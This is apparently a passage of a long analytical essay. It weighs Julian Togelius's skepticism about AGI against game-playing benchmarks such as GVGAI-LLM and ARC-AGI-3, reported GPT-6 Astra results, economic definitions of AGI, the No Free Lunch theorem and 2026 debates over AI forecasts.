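AlphaZero's descendants have gone well beyond board games. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated matrix multiplication as a game for one player and found procedures with fewer steps than any known. AlphaProof treated each line of a formal proof as a move, and in 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In both cases the researchers first turned the problem into a game in which a computer could work out the result of every move and score the end. Planning a career or calming a child can't be turned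 into such a game, but for problems that can, the announcer was closer to the truth than Togelius sarcastically implies.

A program's skill can also be fragile within the game it plays. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program modelled on AlphaZero. Their program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to misjudge stones arranged in a ring. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play.

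### The test Togelius proposes

In a 2026 paper, Togelius and colleagues call for AI that can pick up a game it has never seen, which none of these systems could do. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, the AI should be able to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store with no more practice than a person needs. Togelius and colleagues call this a challenge "that we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* puts the practice time at perhaps tens of hours.

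The paper identifies shortcomings in each of the main methods. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error over millions of games, produces programs that are expert only on the exact levels they trained on, and new colors on the screen can be enough to make them fail. Search of the kind used in chess and Go needs a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games do not offer. Language models learned from text rather than from sequences of moves and results, and when they do finish a famous game, they often have help from software written for that game.

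Requiring one system to manage a hundred very different games may be a bigger obstacle than the time each game takes. Popular Science mentions a curiosity-driven program that needed about four million key presses, or some 37 hours of play, to finish a game. That is slow, since an ordinary player usually grasps even quite new mechanics in under ten hours, but it is still only tens of hours.

Togelius also co-authored a benchmark for language models, *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which adapts 118 small arcade games. At every step the model receives the rules in plain English, the board as a grid of characters, its own position and the possible actions, then picks one action. By default it has no memory of earlier steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, won 10.27% of its attempts and never won on 477 of the 540 levels.

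Nine models then played six of the games, 25 times each. The table compares three of the models with OLETS, a search program that won an international competition on these games. Unlike the models, OLETS can simulate moves before choosing one.

| Game | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | OLETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 8% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Escape | 4% | 44% | 96% | 68% |
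| Sokoban, generated levels | 0% | 52% | 68% | 24% |
| Sokoban, human-made levels | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Zelda | 0% | 72% | 76% | 76% |

In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius says of the language models' results, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." That is fair to GPT-4o-mini and the study's two Llama models, which won almost nothing, but not to Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the six games, Gemini won 54% of the time, the same as OLETS, and did so without a simulator.

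The models still fail in odd ways. In some games the avatar's symbol changes when it picks up a key, and some models concluded that the avatar had disappeared, even though the prompt explained the change. Others repeatedly walked into the same wall. The models averaged 137 consecutive steps of this kind in games they lost, compared with 14 in games they won.

Still, GVGAI-LLM does not test the ability to learn a game, which Togelius says matters most. The player gets the rules at every step, so it doesn't need to learn the game, and it couldn't anyway because it remembers nothing. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test of the hundred commercial games in *AI GAMESTORE*. They had a language model write simplified versions of 100 popular titles from the App Store and Steam, and gave people and seven AI models two minutes on each. The best model reached 8.5% of the median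 human score.

That figure is a geometric mean with a floor of 1%, so complete failures lower it sharply. A model that made no progress in 35 games and scored 27% of the human level in the other 65 would end up at about 8.5%, and the real results look much like that. The models tested were from 2025 and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released a more direct test of learning in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based puzzle games whose player is never told the aim or the rules. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, there are 135 games, 110 of which are not public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has to work out by trial and error how the game behaves and what counts as winning. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finishing in as few actions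 as a person playing for the first time, so it is not just the share of games won. People can complete all of the games, but AI models scored close to zero early on.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president thought might already be AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on games outside the public set. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

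The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next unless the harness sends it back. ARC Prize's standard harness returns only the notes the model wrote down. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier requests, and condenses the record when it gets too long. With the standard harness, Astra has to work out much of the puzzle again before every move, which is slow and expensive. At the same "high" reasoning setting, it scored 54.8% for about $41,000 with the standard harness and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the other.

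OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning.

Togelius and colleagues object to scaffolding written for a particular game, but the second harness contains nothing about any game. It lets a model keep its train of thought between moves, as people do, which seems to make the comparison with them fairer. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, since each company stores reasoning in its own way. The gap between the two harnesses had not closed by early December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the second harness and 70.3% on the standard one, where Anthropic's Claude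 Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

Older evidence from GVGAI-LLM pointed the other way. When Li and colleagues gave six models a record of earlier moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 16% to 64% at Aliens, but o3-mini fell from 52% to 16% at Sokoban, and none of the differences passed a strict statistical test. Perhaps memory helps only models able to use it, or perhaps a log of moves is a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them.

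### What mastery of coding is good for

Models that do badly at simple games can still write excellent software. Togelius and colleagues argue that this is because programming is itself a kind of game, with clear rules, a well-defined goal and immediate feedback from tests, and the models have trained on it extensively. On this view, skill at coding, like skill at chess, is impressive but is little evidence of other abilities.

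ARC-AGI-3 is a problem for the second half of that claim. *Twin* (2026) reports that a leading model scored 7.8% when it played the games directly. The same model scored 61.1% in an ordinary coding harness, and 93.3% when the harness also had it write a program that imitates the game. The model predicts what an action will do, compares the prediction with what happens, corrects the program, and then uses it to plan. The goal is harder to work out than the rules, because every move tests the rules but the model cannot confirm a guess about how to win until it wins.

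AlphaZero's programmers had to write the rules before it could search, but here the model writes them itself, for a game it has just encountered. Coding is therefore no longer one narrow skill among others, because it supplies the simulator that search needs. According to Togelius and colleagues, search can't be used in most games because they lack such a simulator. Astra did something similar without writing a program. ARC Prize found that it recorded the mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had invented, and used them to plan.

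Popular Science quotes Togelius and colleagues as saying that when a language model plays a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure". Since Astra, this is no longer true of small turn-based puzzles. Astra's result does not settle their larger test, which covers popular games on Steam. Some of those are fast, three-dimensional and last for dozens of hours, and no ARC game is much like that. A short program can imitate a grid of colored cells, but it would be very hard to write one that imitates a city full of characters. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from 2025, already plays three-dimensional games, including some that it did not train on.

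Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, took Astra's result as a vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize also warns that a near-perfect score should not count as proof of AGI, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

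Although this can look like another moved goalpost, the ARC-AGI-3 report had said in March, before any model did well, that the gap it measures is "definitionally a moving target". Faisal reports that the foundation plans ARC-AGI-4, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027. Togelius has also fixed a target in advance. His 2026 paper treats failure at new games as evidence that a system would not cope with the real world, but if a model learned all hundred games, he could still conclude, in line with his 2020 essay, that video games never needed general intelligence.

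## GPT-2, GPT-3 and the AGI announcements of 2026

AlphaGo learned from games of Go, and GPT-2 learned from the text of about eight million web pages. A language model like GPT-2 takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. During training, the software adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. To write, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

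Predicting text can require other skills. If a web page gives a sentence in French and then in English, a model has to translate the French to predict the English well. GPT-2 learned some translation and summarizing this way, but did both badly.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion and a very similar design, but it made much better use of examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 got about 34% of three-digit additions right when the prompt contained only the question, and about 80% when solved examples came first. The examples didn't change any parameters, so the model was using them while it read. Size also mattered, since the full model solved every two-digit addition while a version with 13 billion parameters solved only about half. Togelius's identical entries for GPT-2 and GPT-3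 leave out this improvement in using examples.

Four days before the essay appeared, the philosopher David Chalmers wrote on the website Daily Nous that GPT-3 was "showing hints of general intelligence". Togelius's announcer is impressed by fluent prose, but Chalmers pointed to the range of things GPT-3 could do, including learning tasks from a few examples and playing chess and Go, though not especially well. He also said GPT-3 contained no major new technology.

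Togelius's verdict that GPT-3 offered "surface-level coherent text" was fair to much of its longer writing, but not to its arithmetic. It was also a poor guide to what the technology would become. In 2021 OpenAI tested its models on 164 short programming problems. GPT-3 solved none of them, while Codex, a smaller GPT model with extra training on code, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. The success of later models shows that learning to predict text was a much better starting point than the essay suggests. It doesn't show that GPT-3 was intelligent, because later models owe a lot to methods GPT-3 lacked, such as practice on problems whose answers a computer can check.

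### "AGI has arrived"

The essay doesn't name the people who announced AGI, but two very prominent people made such announcements in September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters to decide for themselves whether the model was AGI. *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company did not officially make the claim.

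Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on X. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recalls that Huang had said the same in March, and that in August he had dismissed the milestone as senseless. The March claim, unlike the later one, came with a test. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked Huang about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion.

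The AGI Society pointed out that neither September statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", which Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes. Both statements were weaker in this respect than those of Togelius's announcers, who at least explain why chess or mathematics should require intelligence.

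Brockman had reason to be impressed. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D scene of a city and draft a tax return, and that it helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Brockman was also fairly candid about how vague the term "AGI" is. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. In 2020 Togelius had joked that somebody might build a human-like AI "for religious purposes".

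Before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here, according to Information Age. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same magazine that the term matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Huang's company sells AI chips. These financial interests are a good reason to ask for evidence, but they don't make the claim false.

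Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had already proposed a test of ten very different tasks, agreeing that an AI able to do at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That may be true, but people can at least check an AGI announcement against a test like this.

### The economic definition

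Togelius had criticized the term AGI well before these announcements, in a short post of September 2024 and a longer one, *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025). In the 2024 post, he responds to OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Togelius argues that once a machine does some work better than people, that work loses much of its value and people move on to something else. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that many people would work as management consultants or software developers. He calls this "the ultimate moving goalpost phenomenon", because nobody knows which tasks will seem to need intelligence next.

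He also imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery. The model could offer advice, but it couldn't milk the cows or harvest the wheat, and the economy could support only a few advisers. Whether a machine meets the definition might therefore depend on the century it is in.

Togelius finds it "preposterous" that any technology would be better than people at the work they invent in response to it. But in the past, people could move to new work because the machines that replaced them couldn't do it. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could become a clerk, because a loom can't keep accounts. If a machine could learn new jobs as quickly as people do, changing jobs would no longer help. History supports Togelius only if future machines are as narrow as past ones, which is the point in dispute.

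In the January 2025 post, Togelius tries to give the strongest version of the idea he is attacking. AGI would be a system that can do a large majority, say 90%, of economically important tasks, excluding those that require handling physical objects. It would need only a simple prompt or one example, and it would have to compete with an average human professional on speed, cost and quality.

Togelius thinks that even this version fails. If the tasks are those that matter in January 2025, AGI will mean something else a year later. If they include every task that ever becomes important, nobody could test the claim without waiting decades. He also argues that the definition, taken literally, implies that humanity has reached AGI several times, since the printing press replaced scribes and computers replaced typesetters. That last argument is wrong, because copying manuscripts was never close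 to 90% of people's non-physical work.

The objection to a fixed date isn't very strong either. Statisticians face the same problem with inflation, because people buy different things from one decade to the next. They choose a basket of goods, say which year it comes from and update it from time to time, and nobody concludes that inflation is meaningless. Togelius concedes that a dated list of tasks "sounds like a viable definition of something", but he expected a concept that people talk about so much to last longer than a year.

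Researchers could also get around the problem of future tasks by measuring how quickly a system learns jobs that are new to it, rather than waiting to see which jobs appear. Togelius's 2026 challenge, in which an AI has to learn a hundred popular video games, works on the same principle.

His complaint about how people use the word is more convincing. He argues that "AGI" is lazy because it lets speakers avoid saying which abilities they mean and where those abilities would matter. It is misleading because one listener imagines a robot, another a godlike being, and the speaker may only mean a language model that writes very good code. The word also suggests a single event that divides history into before and after. Brockman now more or less agrees with this point. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls that OpenAI once expected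 a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and says that "it hasn't played out like that at all."

Togelius asks anyone who uses the term "AGI" in an argument to replace it with a more precise one. He praises Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for writing about "powerful AI" instead and going through particular fields in detail. But doubts of this kind can quickly become outdated. To illustrate how hard it is to decide what counts as thinking, Togelius lists falling in love, making a carbonara and proving the Riemann hypothesis. An AI helped to prove the hypothesis 22 months after the post.

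### The No Free Lunch theorem

Before he turns to the economy, Togelius says that the No Free Lunch theorem rules out a machine that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version of the theorem in 1997, for methods that search for the best option among many.

Suppose there are three closed boxes, and each one either holds a coin or is empty. That makes eight possible arrangements. You open the first box and find nothing, which leaves four. The second box holds a coin in two of them, and so does the third. Whatever rule you use to choose the next box, your chance is one half. Wolpert and Macready proved that the same holds for any finite number of boxes and possible contents:

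$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here f is a problem (one way of filling the boxes), m is the number of boxes opened, d is the list of contents found, and a₁ and a₂ are any two search methods that never open the same box twice. The sums run over all possible problems. Because the sums are equal, the two methods do equally well on average, and neither beats opening boxes at random. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on others.

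Togelius's conclusion follows, because if no method beats random search on average, none can solve every problem without opening every box. But the theorem gives every arrangement the same weight, and almost all arrangements have no pattern. For example, fewer than one in 500 strings of zeros and ones of a given length can be shortened by even ten digits.

The problems people face are full of patterns, which is why experience helps. In a 2023 paper on the theorem, Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues argue that real data are much simpler than random data, and that neural networks favor simple explanations. They found that networks designed for images could also learn from tables of data unrelated to images. The tradeoff is that such a system does badly on random noise, where nobody needs it to do well.

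For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to the definition of intelligence that Togelius worked with in 2011. That definition gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones, so some agents can score higher than others.

Togelius uses the theorem only against the most extreme meaning of AGI, and he asks whether a space of all possible problems would have anything to do with what humans care about. It probably wouldn't. Averaged over all possible problems, people do no better than chance either, yet they run hospitals and build bridges. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether someone could build a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

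### Are language models different?

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan posed a more serious challenge to Togelius's whole history. In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, Sloan (2026) argues that the important word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general". Landmark systems such as AlphaGo did only what their makers had trained them to do. Language models also had a narrow training task, but to everyone's surprise it gave them a huge range of abilities.

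If Sloan is right, people may not get used to language models the way they got used to Deep Blue, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while a language model can draft contracts, lay out circuit boards and prove theorems.

Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to the GPT-3 paper of 2020, but overstates the results in saying that GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained specifically for them. GPT-3 stood out for how many tasks it could do at all, and it beat specialized models on only a few tests. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it scored 71.8 with examples in the prompt, against 89.0 for the best specialized model. On one of those tasks, deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than guessing.

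Sloan also imagines showing the models of 2026 to the people who wrote that paper, and he has no doubt that they would call the models AGI. *AGI is Here*, a blog post from February 2026, similarly applies the standards its author would probably have set in 2018, such as the ability to plan and to reason about new things. People can easily misremember their old standards, so this is weaker evidence than a test written down at the time. Still, both writers have noticed that people inside the industry can move the goalposts too, which Togelius leaves out of his account.

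Sloan suspected that AI companies were reluctant to declare AGI because a goal that is always just ahead brings in more money and electricity. Eight months later, Walsh suspected that OpenAI was declaring AGI for the money. Because a financial motive can explain both silence and announcements, it doesn't help much in deciding whether AGI is here.

Togelius's best reply builds on the essay's point that people mostly face problems from a world they built to suit themselves. Language models learn from what people have written about that world, so their range may reflect how much people have written down rather than a general faculty. The models' abilities are also very uneven. The AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. A mathematician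 who could solve those FrontierMath problems would be unlikely to fail more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks.

This is a good reason to doubt that the models have a single general ability. But Togelius thinks the same about people, whose abilities he calls "a motley bunch". If such abilities are enough for a person to count as intelligent in the everyday sense, they should be enough for a machine, provided it has a wide enough range of them and can learn more. Sloan admits that the models fall short here. They have little access to the physical world, and he contrasts their "immediate generality" with the "eventual generality" of a diligent human, who can keep working at an unfamiliar problem until they solve it. His example, in January, was the kind of new puzzle that Chollet designs, and Astra has since done extremely well on those.

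### Two statements in November 2026

On 4 November Togelius and five other researchers published an article about the risk of an AI catastrophe. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of an AI apocalypse should be tiny, and that the energy used in the race to build AGI is the more serious threat.

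In their paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expect AI to do all AI research by 2028 and each improvement to speed up the next. Hattiangadi and colleagues reply that progress could get stuck on chip design, data or some idea that nobody has had yet. They add that no one can give a precise roadmap to AGI, because anyone who knew how to achieve it would have done so already.

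Six days later, in *Advice for young researchers* (2026), Togelius wrote that AI agents had been mediocre at coding and terrible at maths two years earlier, but were now "in some senses, superhuman" at both. He says an agent given a research idea will produce a finished paper. In his own field, the paper is usually solid, dull and badly written, about as good as what used to be a respectable first paper by a PhD student. He expects agents to be much better at designing and running complicated research projects next year, and better again the year after.

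The two statements are in tension, though they don't strictly contradict each other. An agent can be superhuman at coding and maths without being AGI, and Togelius shares responsibility for the article's wording with five other people. But Hattiangadi and colleagues see no evidence that AI systems are even remotely likely to work out how to build AGI by themselves, while Togelius describes agents that already do a junior researcher's work in AI, his own field, and are improving quickly. His description is evidence for Chan and colleagues' view about 2028, though it doesn't prove them right.

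The possible bottlenecks also don't justify so much confidence. They make the forecast uncertain, and Hattiangadi and colleagues themselves call it "highly uncertain" at one point, which is a much weaker charge than "baseless". People can also know how to build something before anyone has built it. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained in 1940 how an atomic bomb could work, five years before anyone exploded one. And people can build something without a roadmap. According to Sloan, the range of things language models could do surprised even the people who made them.

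Saying both that nobody knows how to build AGI and that nobody can define it raises a deeper problem. If the term has no usable meaning, "AGI is not coming soon" is as meaningless as "AGI has arrived". Togelius could consistently answer that he is using his opponents' term and that their forecast fails whatever they mean by it, but he would then have to check the forecast against each meaning separately.

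The forecast certainly fails if AGI means a machine that can solve every possible problem, though hardly anyone is predicting such a machine. His own version is a system that can do 90% of the non-physical work that mattered in January 2025. Saying that there is no roadmap doesn't settle whether the forecast holds for that version. The answer depends on how many of those tasks AI can already do, how well, and how fast the number is growing. His post on research agents is a small piece of evidence for the forecast that he and his co-authors call baseless.
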